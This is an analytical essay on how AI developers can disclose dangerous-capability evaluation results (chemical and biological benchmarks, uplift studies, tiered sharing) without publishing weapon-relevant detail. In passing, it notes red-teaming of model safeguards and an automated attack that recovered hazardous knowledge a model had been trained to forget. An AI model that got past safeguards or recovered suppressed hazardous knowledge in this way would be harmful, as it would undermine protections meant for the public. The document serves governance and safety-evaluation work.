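# Non-Operational Risk Disclosure: Informing Governance Without Weapon-Relevant Detail

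## What a risk disclosure is for, and which details count as operational

A risk disclosure tells people outside an organisation what dangers its system poses and what the organisation has done about them. Developers of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) publish many such documents, because a model that can reason about biology or computer code may help both researchers and attackers. Much of the evidence comes from dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether a system can help with serious harm such as making a weapon. Readers need to know something about what the testers asked in order to judge the result, but some of those questions may be useful to an attacker. Operational detail is information that would help someone carry out an attack, as opposed to information about how large or likely the risk is.

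### The documents

The most familiar risk disclosure is the model report, also called a system card or model card, which a developer usually publishes when it releases a model. It covers the tests the developer ran, the results and the safeguards. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a proposed standard for reporting tests for chemical and biological risks, notes that companies base important safety claims on these reports but vary widely in how much they explain about the tests.

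A safety framework contains rules rather than results. The developer states in advance which levels of dangerous ability, called capability thresholds, would lead it to apply stronger safeguards. METR's *Safety and Security Framework* (2025), a sample that the evaluation group wrote for a hypothetical developer, sets out a process of identifying risks, analysing them, and deciding which are acceptable. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is in actual use, and the version in effect since July 8, 2026 pairs each threshold with the company's planned protections and with more demanding recommendations for the whole industry.

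Under the same policy, Anthropic commits to publishing a risk report every three to six months, regardless of when it releases models. The report covers every model publicly available on a given date, plus internal models that the company judges to pose markedly greater risks of certain kinds. It combines threat models (who might cause harm, how, and what help they would need), test results and safeguards, and Anthropic must explain in it whether the benefits justify the remaining risk.

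Incident reports describe something that has already gone wrong. California's Senate Bill 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, calls for documents of all four kinds, according to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*. Under the bill, the California Legislature's *Artificial intelligence models*, large developers post the framework on their websites but send summaries of the risks from internal use to the state's Office of Emergency Services, which must also open a channel for incident reports from developers and the public. In the European Union, developers who sign the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI agree to track and report serious incidents and to work through a full risk-management process before major deployment decisions, as CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains.

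### Four readers and what they have to decide

The public decides, mostly collectively and through politics, how far to trust a developer and what to demand of governments. McCaslin and colleagues want disclosure to help society avoid both excessive and insufficient caution, and to give it time to prepare defences before a dangerous ability arrives. Citizens need to know the overall level of risk, whether the model crossed a threshold the developer had set beforehand, what safeguards are in use, and whether anyone independent took part in the assessment. They can learn all of this without seeing any test questions. California's lawmakers chose much the same facts. According to the Legislature's analysis of the bill, a large developer's transparency report must describe its risk assessments and state whether third parties were involved and whether the model reached any risk threshold.

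Expert reviewers have the narrower job of deciding whether the evidence supports the developer's conclusion. They need to know the threat model, how the test was built, which people the developer compared the model with, how hard the developer tried to draw out the model's best performance, and how uncertain the score is. McCaslin and colleagues argue against taking a company's word, citing Volkswagen, which manipulated its emissions tests, and the drug company Merck, which obscured worrying data about its painkiller Vioxx for five years.

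A regulator decides whether to open an inquiry, demand access to a model or force it off the market. The European Commission's power to do these things began on August 2, 2026, according to the timetable in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. To judge compliance, a regulator needs to know what the developer promised, what it did, and what the complete record contains. Under the *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter*, the EU's AI Office can request the latest version of whatever parts of a model's documentation it needs for its tasks, but it must state a legal basis and a purpose. Because it has to ask, it still depends on public documents to first notice that something is worth asking about.

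A debate about attackers and experts easily leaves out buyers, who are mostly firms that build products on someone else's model. They choose between suppliers and then decide which safeguards to add, so they need to know the model's limits, which protections still work after integration, and whether different suppliers' figures are comparable. The EU's *Model Documentation Form* marks each item for the AI Office, national authorities or these downstream firms, which should receive the items meant for them without having to ask. The appliedAI Institute's *Code of Practice Position Paper* criticized the third draft of the Code for sending risk-management documents only to the AI Office, which would leave downstream firms guessing about a supplier's decisions and perhaps make them less willing to adopt the model.

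### How true information does harm

The philosophy paper *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. It sorts these hazards by the form the information takes. Specific data, such as a blueprint, can be dangerous, but so can a general idea without data, because a capable reader may need only a hint or the knowledge that the thing is possible.

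A discussion can create an attention hazard even when every fact in it is already published. Someone who wants to do harm has countless options to search through, and a discussion that dwells on the most potent ones shortens the search. In *Information Hazards in Biotechnology*, Lewis, Millett and colleagues (2018) report that American concern about bioterrorism prompted Al-Qaeda to start a bioterrorism programme. Out of the same worry, Esvelt (2018) deliberately left the citations out of a paragraph in *Inoculating science against potential pandemics and information hazards*, arguing that each link to hazardous material already in public makes it a little easier for everyone to find.

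Secrecy can also guide an adversary. Bostrom notes that an adversary who sees someone trying to hide an idea may infer that it is valuable. His example is *Spycatcher*, a rather dull memoir that became a bestseller after the British government tried to ban it. Lewis and colleagues add that a public dispute over whether a finding should have been published shows bad actors which approaches experts fear. A developer who redacts part of a report therefore has to consider what the redaction itself reveals.

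Bostrom's typology names types of information hazard, but he expressly declined to estimate how common or serious these harms are, or how they compare with the benefits of information. Calling a sentence an information hazard therefore does not settle a dispute about it. McCaslin and colleagues come closer to a usable test by listing three examples, all of which involve detailed information about how to acquire a chemical or biological weapon, how to accomplish a critical part of an attack, or specific pathogens, if that information is not widely known in the last case. The list does not include scores, sample sizes or verdicts, and it does not rule out discussing the subject as a whole.

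### One evaluation at five levels of detail

An invented case shows which details count as operational. A developer wants to know whether its model could help a novice rescue failed laboratory work, on the theory that such failures stop most novices. It could publish its findings at any of five levels of detail, each including the ones above it.

| Level | What the invented report prints |
|---|---|
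| Verdict | The model did not reach our threshold for helping novices make a weapon. |
| Score with baseline | It answered 41% of questions correctly. Specialists averaged 63% and science undergraduates 38%. |
| Method | The test had 60 written-answer questions. Two specialists marked every answer and agreed on 88% of them. Five runs gave scores from 37% to 45%. Safety refusals were off. Before testing, we fixed 50% as the level of concern. |
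| Redacted sample question | Work on (material removed) fails at (step removed). Name the likeliest cause and the remedy. (Answer removed, about 200 words.) This question is harder than 55% of the test. |
| Full question and answer | The same question and answer with nothing removed. |

The verdict on whether the model crossed the threshold gives a reviewer a claim to hold the developer to later, but no way to test it now. An attacker learns almost nothing from the verdict unless the model did cross the threshold, in which case the attacker learns which model to try. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, accordingly warns in *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* against drawing undue attention to especially vulnerable models.

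With the score and the baseline, the reviewer can begin to question the verdict. A score of 41% means little alone, since the test might be trivial or nearly impossible. Compared with the undergraduates' 38% and the specialists' 63%, it fits the verdict, whereas a score of 70% would need explaining. An attacker learns from these figures that this model is a mediocre adviser. The Frontier Model Forum would publish the human baseline and thinks doing so is unlikely to add to the risk.

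A reviewer learns most from the description of the method. If the developer had left refusals on, the 41% might reflect questions the model declined rather than questions it could not answer. McCaslin and colleagues warn that results from safeguarded models alone make a system look less dangerous than it would be once someone gets around the safeguards. They also cite OpenAI's report on its o3 model, for which the company turned a published multiple-choice benchmark into open-ended questions. This may well have improved the test, but outsiders can only follow the change if the developer documents it. Such details, including the number of questions and the rate at which two markers agreed, do not help an attacker build a weapon.

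Some details of a test's method are hard to classify as either risk information or operational detail. Testers often try to raise a model's performance by giving it tools or training it further, and an exact account of how they did this could show others how to get dangerous help from the same model. Many of the experts the Frontier Model Forum consulted wanted these techniques in public reports, but there was too little consensus for the Forum's brief to recommend it. The brief instead suggests publishing less specific information, such as the hours spent or the general approach.

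A redacted sample lets the reviewer see whether the question calls for reasoning or recall, and whether it resembles the problem in the threat model. The remark about difficulty matters because a developer could otherwise choose its easiest or most alarming item. McCaslin and colleagues accept heavy cuts as long as the remaining text still conveys how complex the task is. An attacker sees only the redacted text, but a specialist may be able to fill a gap from its context, so whoever makes the cuts has to reread what remains with that in mind.

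A reviewer needs the full question and answer to check the answer key, mark the response again, or put the identical question to a rival's model. The same text also gives an attacker working advice that specialists have already checked for errors, which is operational detail by any definition. Even harmless test questions may be worth keeping private. *The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a statement of AI safety research priorities, calls for evaluation materials to be kept secure so that developers cannot game them.

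The boundary will not always be this easy to see. Lewis and colleagues say no clear line separates safe from hazardous biological information, partly because the danger depends on the reader. A lone amateur may be unable to use a fact that a capable state could exploit, but may need a hint that a sophisticated group would find unaided. Their working test is whether a piece of information adds significantly to the capacity for harm beyond what is already widely available. The first two levels of the invented report clearly add less than that unless the verdict is alarming, and so does most of the third.

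### Security secrets and trade secrets

Developers also withhold information unrelated to weapons. Bostrom distinguishes the enemy hazard, in which information strengthens someone who means harm, from the intellectual property hazard, in which a rival firm obtains information and weakens its owner's competitive position. Publication endangers the public in the first case and costs the company money in the second, so the remedies differ. A reviewer bound by a confidentiality agreement can usually read a training recipe without danger to anyone, while a working answer about a weapon remains dangerous whoever receives it. Some security details need protection only for a limited time. The Frontier Model Forum would allow wider sharing of a model's specific weakness once the developer has repaired it, or after a fixed period such as twelve months.

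In practice, security and commercial motives for withholding information tend to appear together. McCaslin and colleagues use a single goal to excuse developers from publishing national security risks and proprietary methods. The Forum lists misuse, proprietary concerns and attention hazards in one sentence as reasons for keeping training data private. Anthropic does list intellectual property and public safety as separate reasons for cutting material from a risk report, alongside legal duties and personal privacy. It also commits to disclosing every cut and trying to justify each one briefly. Readers who know which reason applies can judge whether it is plausible, whereas the word "sensitive" alone could mean that the passage would help a terrorist or that it would help a competitor. Song and colleagues say that even competing developers could find it in their own interest to share some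 information, such as carefully defined risk thresholds.

### The tension, and five answers to it

Some of the details that make results checkable and comparable also help an attacker. The clearest example is a full question with its answer, but exact elicitation techniques and fully specified threat models can also help. Many other details do not, such as the number of questions, the human baseline, the spread between runs, the state of the safeguards, and the date on which the developer set its pass mark. A developer who withholds those on security grounds should explain how disclosing them would help an attacker.

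The conflict between informing readers and withholding harmful detail is greatest when a model is dangerous. Some experts cited by the Frontier Model Forum want more transparency when a developer claims that its model lacks a dangerous ability, because outsiders need to check the claim and there is less harmful information to withhold. Once a model has crossed a risk threshold, the Forum accepts that researchers may keep most of the potentially harmful information private and publish little more than an overall risk level. Readers would then have the least evidence about the most dangerous systems, although a developer's admission that its model is dangerous is at least not self-serving.

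There are five main ways to disclose risk without giving away hazardous detail. The first is to publish everything that bears on the result and cut only the hazardous content. The second is to give different readers different amounts, with the fullest account going to a small circle of trusted people. The third is to publish a redacted report and have an outside reviewer, who has read the missing passages, state publicly whether the cuts change the conclusion. The fourth and most cautious is to publish only the verdict, because any further detail might help someone do harm. The fifth and most technical is to prove a claim about the evidence without showing the evidence.

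## The case for full public reporting with only the hazardous content removed

Most of what a reviewer needs is harmless, so supporters of full public reporting argue that developers should publish all the harmless details in a standard form, cut only the passages that would help an attacker, and account for what they cut.

Harmless details can undermine an evaluation's verdict. In the invented evaluation above, the model scored 41%, below the 50% level of concern, and its score varied little across the five runs. But all five runs used the same 60 questions. A reviewer who knows how many questions there were can estimate how the model would do on others of the same kind. The 95% confidence interval is about 29% to 54%, so the model's true ability may be above the level of concern.

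STREAM, the reporting standard that McCaslin and colleagues published in August 2025, is the most detailed version of this position. They built it from an earlier checklist by one of them and revised it after consulting 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. McCaslin and colleagues then clarified the wording after five people tried a near-final draft on two recent model reports. They argue that model reports look like scientific papers but often omit the basic methods that make a scientific paper credible. Medicine faced a similar problem and adopted the CONSORT guidelines, which list what researchers must report about a clinical trial.

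McCaslin and colleagues also have practical reasons for wanting a standard form. Several teams may contribute to a model report under a tight commercial deadline, and with a checklist they know what they must include. Many of the criteria take only a few sentences to meet, and the paper includes a three-page template. All the information must appear in one document, so a developer that uses a public test has to repeat any human expert scores the test's designers collected, because readers may otherwise never find them.

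### The 28 criteria and how reviewers score them

STREAM has six groups of criteria. For each criterion, a developer must meet a minimum to get any credit and further requirements to get full credit. The table gives one example from each group.

| Group | Number of criteria | Example of a minimum | What full credit adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | 3 | The kind of attacker, the kind of weapon and the AI ability of concern | Why this test is a good measure of that ability |
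| Test construction, grading and scoring | 9 | The number of questions put to the model | If the test is part of a longer one, the original length and how the developer chose the part |
| Model elicitation | 3 | Which safeguards were on, and whether testers tried to get past them | How hard they tried, for instance in hours |
| Model performance | 3 | A margin of uncertainty for the score | The number of runs |
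| Baseline performance | 5 | How many people took the test, and their qualifications | How the developer recruited them |
| Results interpretation | 5 | Which results would have led to a higher risk rating | Whether the developer registered this in advance with the public or a credible outsider |

A report earns 1 point on a criterion if it contains all of the required minimum and all or most of the other details. The minimum alone earns half a point, and an incomplete minimum earns nothing, however much other detail the developer supplies. Reviewers score each test in the report separately, except on the interpretation criteria, which they can score once for all the tests. Some criteria apply only to tests with human markers, and others only to tests with automated ones. A multiple-choice test with no human comparison group is scored on 19 of the 28 criteria.

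McCaslin and colleagues think a report that falls short of full marks on any criterion does not give outsiders enough to scrutinise the tests independently. Half points recognise honest but incomplete efforts. A developer can easily fall short. The invented report, for example, compares the model with specialists and undergraduates but does not give the number of people in either group, so it would score zero on that criterion. The developer could correct this with one sentence that contains no information about weapons.

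Some of the most revealing questions are in the interpretation group, and they are about the company rather than the science. A developer must state how long its safety team had to consider the results before release, because a gap of a few hours or days suggests a hurried decision. It must also report any notable disagreement over what the results meant, and say how much better the model might perform within three to six months as people find new ways to use it, or within 12 to 24 months if the developer releases it openly.

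### Threat models, pass marks and sample questions

The threat model is one of the three criteria that come closest to hazardous material, but developers can meet the minimum by naming broad categories of concern, such as known or novel pathogens. In the sample text that McCaslin and colleagues supply, the attackers are a small group with at most an undergraduate science degree and about $15,000, and the developer assumes that specialised laboratory technique is a major barrier for many of them. For full credit, a developer must also disclose any major limitation of the test. In the sample, the developer acknowledges that the test does not specifically cover pathogens that people have used as weapons.

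Publishing a threat model of this kind could create an attention hazard, since attackers could learn which step experts consider difficult. But many companies already describe their main threat models in their safety frameworks, so attackers would learn little new from a summary in the model report. The summary would still be quite useful to reviewers, who could ask, for example, whether a written test measures the right thing if the barrier is laboratory skill.

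The criterion on pass marks requires developers to say what a score could prove. A test may be able to rule a dangerous capability out but not in, or the reverse. If a test is much easier than the real task, a model that fails it almost certainly cannot do the real task, but a model that passes may still be unable to. In the specimen, undergraduates average 60% on a multiple-choice test about laboratory problems. The developer treats a lower score as strong evidence that the model lacks the ability, and treats a score of 60% or more as weak evidence that the model has it and follows up with further tests.

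To earn full credit, a developer must publish these score ranges, justify them and say whether it chose them before or after testing. A developer that chooses them afterwards can set the threshold just above its own model's score. The same reasoning applies to the overall conclusion. The specimen developer would have raised its risk rating if at least three of five conditions held, one of which was that the model increased novices' success by 30 percentage points. It gave these conditions to the British and American government institutes before testing began.

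The sample question is the most sensitive of the three. McCaslin and colleagues print an invented question and its answer, both heavily redacted to hide the organism, the aim of the work and every step of the procedure. The remaining text shows that the answer must have four parts and what kind of laboratory the respondent may assume. McCaslin and colleagues replace the missing passages with notes giving their approximate length, about 600 words for one and 450 for another, and report that the question is at the 54th percentile of the test for difficulty. A reader can tell that answering requires a long, connected plan rather than a remembered fact, and that the developer did not pick an unusually easy or hard question.

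The reader still cannot tell whether the answer is correct and has to take the developer's word that the question is typical. The example also reveals the general type of work, which a more cautious editor might remove. Even so, it shows that a developer can publish some information about a dangerous question without publishing the question itself.

### Withheld details and the attestation rule

Some details remain hazardous even after a few words are cut. If testers found a reliable way past a model's safeguards, for instance, the method itself is hazardous. McCaslin and colleagues let developers withhold such material without losing points if the model report states that the developer gave this specific information to an independent party, such as a government AI safety institute. That party must then publish an attestation about the material it has seen.

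The paper marks the criteria where developers are most likely to need this rule, but they may use it wherever they reasonably believe that publication would be against the public interest. Developers therefore lose points if they say nothing about a sensitive item, but not if they let an outsider examine it. Readers can still learn that the evidence exists and how much it mattered. In the sample text, the developer reports that it tested 12 further threat scenarios that it cannot describe, and lists the results as important evidence for its conclusion.

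Much depends on the outsider who provides the attestation. STREAM requires only that the attestation be relevant to the withheld information, so a vague sentence of approval could be enough. Having a reviewer judge every redaction is a separate, fuller proposal. Suitable reviewers exist. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, has assessed several models before release, including GPT-5.6 Sol, and has published some of its findings independently of the developers. Two of STREAM's authors listed SecureBio as their affiliation, so the rule would create demand for work that their organisation does.

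### Proxy benchmarks

Testers can write less dangerous questions instead of redacting dangerous ones. A proxy benchmark tests knowledge related to the hazardous kind, in the hope that a model's score reflects how it would do on the hazardous questions themselves. Because the proxy questions are public, anyone with access to a model can run them and check the developer's reported score, which is impossible with a private test.

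The best-known example is the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a set of 4,157 multiple-choice questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry that cost more than $200,000 to develop. Li, Pan and colleagues released it in *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024), objecting that existing tests were private and covered only a few routes to harm. Specialists first described how an attacker might proceed in each field, then wrote questions about knowledge that precedes the dangerous knowledge, is closely related to it or forms one component of it.

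The team screened the questions in stages. It immediately excluded any question that experts flagged as sensitive. Most of the experts' concerns were about biology and chemistry, so two additional specialists examined every question in those subjects and decided whether it was sensitive. With help from outside lawyers, the team also checked the whole set against US export controls, including the rules on arms and on goods with both civilian and military uses. People other than a question's author thus decided whether it was safe to publish.

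The screening also gave the team a way to check whether the public questions were a good proxy. The team had removed 122 sensitive biology questions and kept them as a private test. It gave the private and public questions to two open models, before and after training meant to erase their hazardous knowledge. Each model scored about the same on the private questions as on the public ones, and the training lowered both scores. This is good evidence that the public questions can stand in for more sensitive ones in the same format. But it comes from two models and one subject, and it cannot show that someone who knows the answers could make a weapon.

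Li and colleagues say that a low score is more informative than a high one. A model that scores low probably lacks knowledge an attacker would need, but one that scores high may still be unable to combine its knowledge into a working sequence of steps. High scores were common from the start. In 2024, one of the two open models, with 34 billion parameters, answered 76% of the biology questions correctly, compared with 25% for guessing. McCaslin and colleagues cite later work in which models levelled off well short of 100% on the biology questions, which suggests that the test no longer separates strong models and that some of its answers are wrong. In their example report, the WMDP score is only supporting evidence, ranked below a trial with novices and an attempt to defeat the safeguards.

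A low score can also mislead if the developer has tried to erase the knowledge from the model. Li and colleagues tested one of their altered models with an automated attack that had extracted the answers from the original in fewer than 50 steps. After 2,500 steps, the altered model still produced only gibberish, but they tried only one question from each of two subjects. McCaslin and colleagues, citing a 2025 study, warn that an adversary may be able to recover knowledge a model appears to have lost. Readers therefore need to know whether the developer trained the model to forget and how hard testers tried to reverse that training, both of which STREAM covers.

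Even the size of a public benchmark can change. *ICCU* (2026), a paper on suppressing hazardous knowledge in models, lists 1,273 biology, 1,987 cybersecurity and 408 chemistry questions in WMDP. The total of 3,668 is 489 fewer than Li and colleagues reported. Two developers could therefore report a "WMDP score" based on different sets of questions. Readers would see the difference if both developers stated the number of questions, as STREAM requires.

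### Good reporting of a bad test

Critics can object that STREAM measures the wrong thing. McCaslin and colleagues say that it grades the reporting, not safety, and that a report can meet the standard even when the tests or the risk assessment are badly flawed. A developer might describe an easy and irrelevant test in full detail and score 1 on every criterion. A buyer who saw the total might then mistake it for a safety rating.

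They answer that a full description lets outsiders discover that a test is bad. This is a good answer when the flaw is in the design, as when a developer compares its model with unmotivated volunteers and reports how it recruited and paid them. It is weaker when the developer omits or misstates something. Several requirements apply only "where applicable", and the authors admit that outsiders often will not be able to tell when a developer has ignored one of them. A company willing to falsify its results, as Volkswagen did, could also falsify a STREAM report. Reporting rules make false statements more specific, and so easier to disprove later, but they cannot replace an inspection.

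Developers may also write their reports to satisfy the checklist. McCaslin and colleagues tried to prevent this by replacing vague questions with concrete ones. They ask about the question-writers' expertise and whether anyone independent checked the answer key, rather than whether the report describes how the developer made the test. A developer can still answer such questions selectively, but it cannot satisfy them with a paragraph of general assurances.

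### Cyber tests, human trials and the safety institutes' guidance

The other main objection is that version 1 covers only benchmarks for chemical and biological risks. McCaslin and colleagues think it would be relatively straightforward to extend it to cybersecurity, or to tests of whether a model can improve itself. They expected to revise it, and *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared it with three developers' earlier reports, partly to learn which criteria would be hard to meet. Until the standard is extended, a developer can follow version 1 closely even though the standard doesn't cover some of the developer's most important evidence.

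Trials with people are the most obvious gap. Uplift studies measure how much an AI system helps people with a difficult task by having participants attempt it with or without the system. McCaslin and colleagues interviewed people who had run such studies and offered preliminary advice, but they did not write criteria. Their advice shows how much a reader needs to know about a study. Researchers may ask participants to make a harmless substance instead of a dangerous one, and the substitute may be easier or harder to produce. The comparison group may get AI help by accident because search engines now include it. A company that recruits its own employees may get participants who are more skilled than most attackers.

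*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) recommends that developers publish the scores of people alone, the AI alone and the two together, along with the ratio between them and confidence intervals. Developers could release all of these figures without describing the task in any detail, but they would still need to choose their terms carefully. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift" as its main label because the word implies that AI improved people's performance, which the evidence does not always support.

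In cybersecurity, *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) takes much the same position as STREAM, calling for tests whose design, scoring and difficulty are clear and, ideally, open to inspection by the wider community. Many cyber tests require a model to carry out a task with tools rather than answer questions. STREAM was written mainly for question-and-answer tests, but it has a few requirements for tool-based ones, including a description of the tools and of what counts as success.

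National AI safety institutes have now issued their own guidance. In the United States, NIST invited comments on a draft of *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* until March 31, 2026. The AAIMES Network, an international network to which several institutes belong, followed in July with a joint document, the *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026). It covers tests that a computer can run and score, but not attempts to break safeguards or tests of AI agents, which act over many steps. The network says that many of its practices also apply to agents, but that agents raise further questions, such as how to set up the sealed environment they run in.

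ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post from Canada's federal industry department, is the institutes' most direct treatment of disclosure. It recommends as much transparency as possible by default and, at a minimum, publishing the purpose of the test, the method, the exact model and settings, the limits and uncertainty of the results, and any conflict of interest. In its example of uncertainty, a model answers 83 of 100 questions correctly, with a 95% confidence interval of 74% to 89%. A second model that scores 87 may therefore be no better, though a buyer who saw only the two scores would probably choose it.

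ISED recommends that evaluators withhold three kinds of material: dangerous datasets, findings about how to defeat safeguards, and test questions that developers might train on. ISED thinks evaluators may have to withhold a large proportion of a test to guard against such training. That limits the use of public benchmarks like WMDP as a common measure. When evaluators withhold a dangerous dataset, ISED recommends that they explain how they created and checked it, describe its general features, and perhaps provide synthetic examples. Synthetic examples avoid the risk that a specialist will fill in the gaps of a redacted question, but readers have to trust that the examples resemble the real questions.

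Supporters of full reporting still have to deal with competing reporting formats. The review behind *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a general framework for reporting AI tests, identified 52 works that propose evaluation practices, frameworks or reporting standards. If every developer adopts a different one, reports may become longer but no easier to compare. ISED wants more consistency between formats but warns that a rigid format could encourage gaming or hold back better methods.

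The approach also works less well for attempts to break safeguards than for tests of knowledge. After removing the dangerous questions from a knowledge test, a developer can still publish much of the rest, including the scores, the marking and the human comparison. But a description of how testers defeated a safeguard may be hazardous throughout, and ISED would withhold from the public any feature of the measure, procedure or test set that could help someone repeat the attack. The developer could still report the hours its testers spent and the number of methods they tried, provided readers could not infer the methods.

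## The case for giving different readers different amounts

An account of how testers got past a model's safeguards may be too dangerous to publish, yet another developer may need it to protect its own model. An editor who can only publish or delete the account will delete it, which also keeps it from people who could have used it safely. Supporters of graded disclosure would therefore give the public whatever is safe for anyone to read, and give government agencies, outside testers and other specialists more through managed access, in which vetted people see sensitive material under agreed conditions. The few engineers who must repair a weakness need its exact details, which most citizens have no use for.

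### The Frontier Model Forum's three tiers

In March 2025, the Frontier Model Forum set out a scheme of this kind for tests of biological risk. It is deliberately cautious and puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to publish. Under the scheme, a developer should share information more widely only when it is highly confident that doing so will not create an information hazard or an attention hazard.

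The tier below the public one is for trusted networks, which may include government agencies, researchers, other AI developers, important vendors and intermediaries. The private tier is for those responsible for guarding against the model's risks, such as its developer or, where appropriate, a government agency. The Forum assigns 18 kinds of information to the three tiers and marks eight that may move between tiers depending on the test results.

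| Tier | Information | Reason for the placement | May move with the results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | Research question | Tells researchers the scope of the test without sensitive details | No |
| Public | Scientific domain | Puts the results in context without harmful detail | No |
| Public | Outline of the methods | Lets outside experts assess the results and gives the public grounds for trust | No |
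| Public | Methods and results of public benchmarks (two items) | Tests that are already public benefit from public discussion | No |
| Public | Participants' expertise and training | Readers need it to judge whether the study is valid | No |
| Public | Models tested | Other researchers can repeat or extend the work | Yes |
| Public | Sample tasks | Make the results tangible and help others build good tests | Yes |
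| Public | Method of analysis | Lets scientists criticise the figures and build on them | Yes |
| Public | Main findings | Support trust in claims about safety | Yes |
| Public | Limitations | Prevent misreading and prompt better studies | No |
| Trusted networks | Full threat models | Experts need to discuss them in technical detail, but wider release could create hazards | Yes |
| Trusted networks | Detailed methods | May include hazardous data or a company's own tests | No |
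| Trusted networks | Detailed analysis and interpretation | Expert comments improve the methods, but specific results may be hazardous | Yes |
| Trusted networks | How testers enhanced the model | Helps others reproduce the result, but could also help someone misuse the model | Yes |
| Private | Specific weaknesses | Could show an attacker how to exploit a particular model | Yes |
| Private | Data used to train a model for a biology benchmark | Misuse, commercial secrecy and attention hazards | No |
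| Private | Private test datasets | Only people whose decisions depend on the data need to see it | No |

Two of the items marked "No" are also somewhat flexible. The Forum accepts in its footnotes that, because of what a test found, some groups may leave out the biological sub-field or describe the participants only in general terms.

The public tier includes the model's accuracy and its general risk level before and after safeguards, but it gives less detail on uplift studies, which are trials with people. These studies are more direct evidence of danger than public benchmarks, yet the Forum would have developers publish a benchmark's methods in full and share an uplift study's detailed methods only within trusted networks, or not at all. Outsiders would still see the type of study, who took part, how they performed and the study's limits, but they could not examine the task closely enough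 to tell whether it resembled the real one.

Threat models are easier to divide between readers. STREAM asks only for a summary, so a developer could publish that and give specialists the full version. For the most severe threats, the Forum would withhold most of the full version even from specialists.

Much also depends on who counts as trusted. The Forum lists suitable kinds of organisation but gives no procedure for admitting one or for challenging a refusal. It suggests that evaluators could share private test data through industry networks such as the Forum itself. An independent scientist who often criticises AI companies might never be invited, despite having the necessary expertise.

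### Enhanced models and repaired weaknesses

The Forum's contributors disagreed most openly about whether developers should publish how they drew out a model's best performance. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) helps explain why many of them favored publication. When testers can only question a model and read its answers, the results depend heavily on the techniques they choose. A score of 41% after an afternoon of simple questions is much weaker evidence that a model lacks a capability than the same score after weeks of further training.

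The Frontier Model Forum lists even "high-level" enhancements in the trusted tier, which conflicts with its suggestion that developers publish the hours spent or the general approach. If that suggestion takes precedence, only the exact method remains in dispute. The danger of publishing the method depends partly on who can use it. Instructions for retraining a model are of little use to outsiders if only the developer can retrain it, but anyone with enough computing power could apply them to a model that is free to download.

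The Forum would let developers share a specific weakness more widely after a repair or a deadline such as 12 months. A repair removes much of the danger, while the deadline prevents a developer from keeping a weakness secret indefinitely by never repairing it. The deadline is harder to defend if the weakness is still unrepaired by then. A developer cannot repair every downloaded copy of a model, and a newer model may have inherited the same fault. Before releasing the details, the developer would need to test its related models as well as the one where it found the weakness. In the meantime, the Forum would let it tell trusted networks that a weakness exists without naming the model or the method, which at least gives other developers a reason to look.

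### What silence reveals

Under the Forum's results-dependent rule, developers would publish more when a model seems to lack an ability and less once it crosses a threshold. The case for publishing more depends on the test being right. If evaluators missed a dangerous ability, the fuller report might describe threat models and sample tasks for a system that can help with them.

If developers publish less only after bad results, readers can infer a bad result from a thin report. Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 models cross a threshold and each gets a thin report. If developers also publish thin reports on 5% of the other 900, for commercial or other reasons, 69% of the 145 thin reports will concern dangerous models. If they publish thin reports on half of the safe models, the figure falls to 18%. A thin report reveals nothing about the result only if thin reports are equally common after good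 and bad results.

Commercial pressure makes the signal stronger. A developer with good results wants customers to see them, so customers come to read a thin report as bad news. A developer with middling results then has a reason to publish too, so that nobody mistakes its model for the worst. Economists call this unravelling. It helps buyers, who can infer poor results from a thin report, but attackers can make the same inference.

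In the Forum's scheme, the developer may publish the overall risk level anyway, so the leak comes from smaller omissions. If a developer's reports usually name the sub-fields it tested and the latest one says only "biology", readers can guess that something in a sub-field worried the company. If the reports usually cover three sub-fields and the latest covers two, readers know which one. Leaving out a model's name gives little protection when the company has only a handful of models and the report names all the others.

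A developer could avoid much of this by fixing the level of disclosure before testing. STREAM already gives credit for registering in advance which results would raise the risk rating, and the developer could register a list of what it will publish at the same time. But the right level is hard to choose. A high level could oblige the developer to publish something hazardous after a bad result, while a low level would leave outsiders with little information about the models that developers call safe, and claims of safety are the ones outsiders most need to check.

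The best compromise is probably a public report that covers the same items every time, limited to those the developer could safely publish even after the worst result it can foresee. Everything else would go into a confidential annex, which would exist even when it contained nothing alarming. American agencies do something similar when they refuse to confirm or deny that they hold certain records. This hides whether the records exist only if the agencies also refuse when there are none. The annex's length would have to stay private too, since a sudden jump from 10 pages to 90 would be informative.

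Such a commitment can conceal which test or sub-field caused the concern. It cannot, and should not, conceal that a model has crossed a threshold, because California requires large developers to disclose this and customers may notice the stronger safeguards anyway. Testers will sometimes find a danger that nobody foresaw, and the developer will then need an exception to its own list. Readers will recognise the exception as bad news, though they may not be able to tell what kind.

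### The H5N1 papers of 2011 and 2012

Graded disclosure also needs a working channel to the people meant to receive the extra material. Two papers on the H5N1 influenza virus tested whether governments could create such a channel at short notice. In 2011, Ron Fouchier's group at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam submitted one to *Science*, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's group at the University of Wisconsin–Madison submitted the other to *Nature*. The US government, which had funded the research, asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity to review both.

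In December, the board, which could only advise, recommended that the journals publish the general conclusions without the details that would let someone repeat the experiments. The government said it would work on a way to give the missing details to people with a legitimate need for them, and the editor of *Science* said the journal's response would depend heavily on a written plan for doing so.

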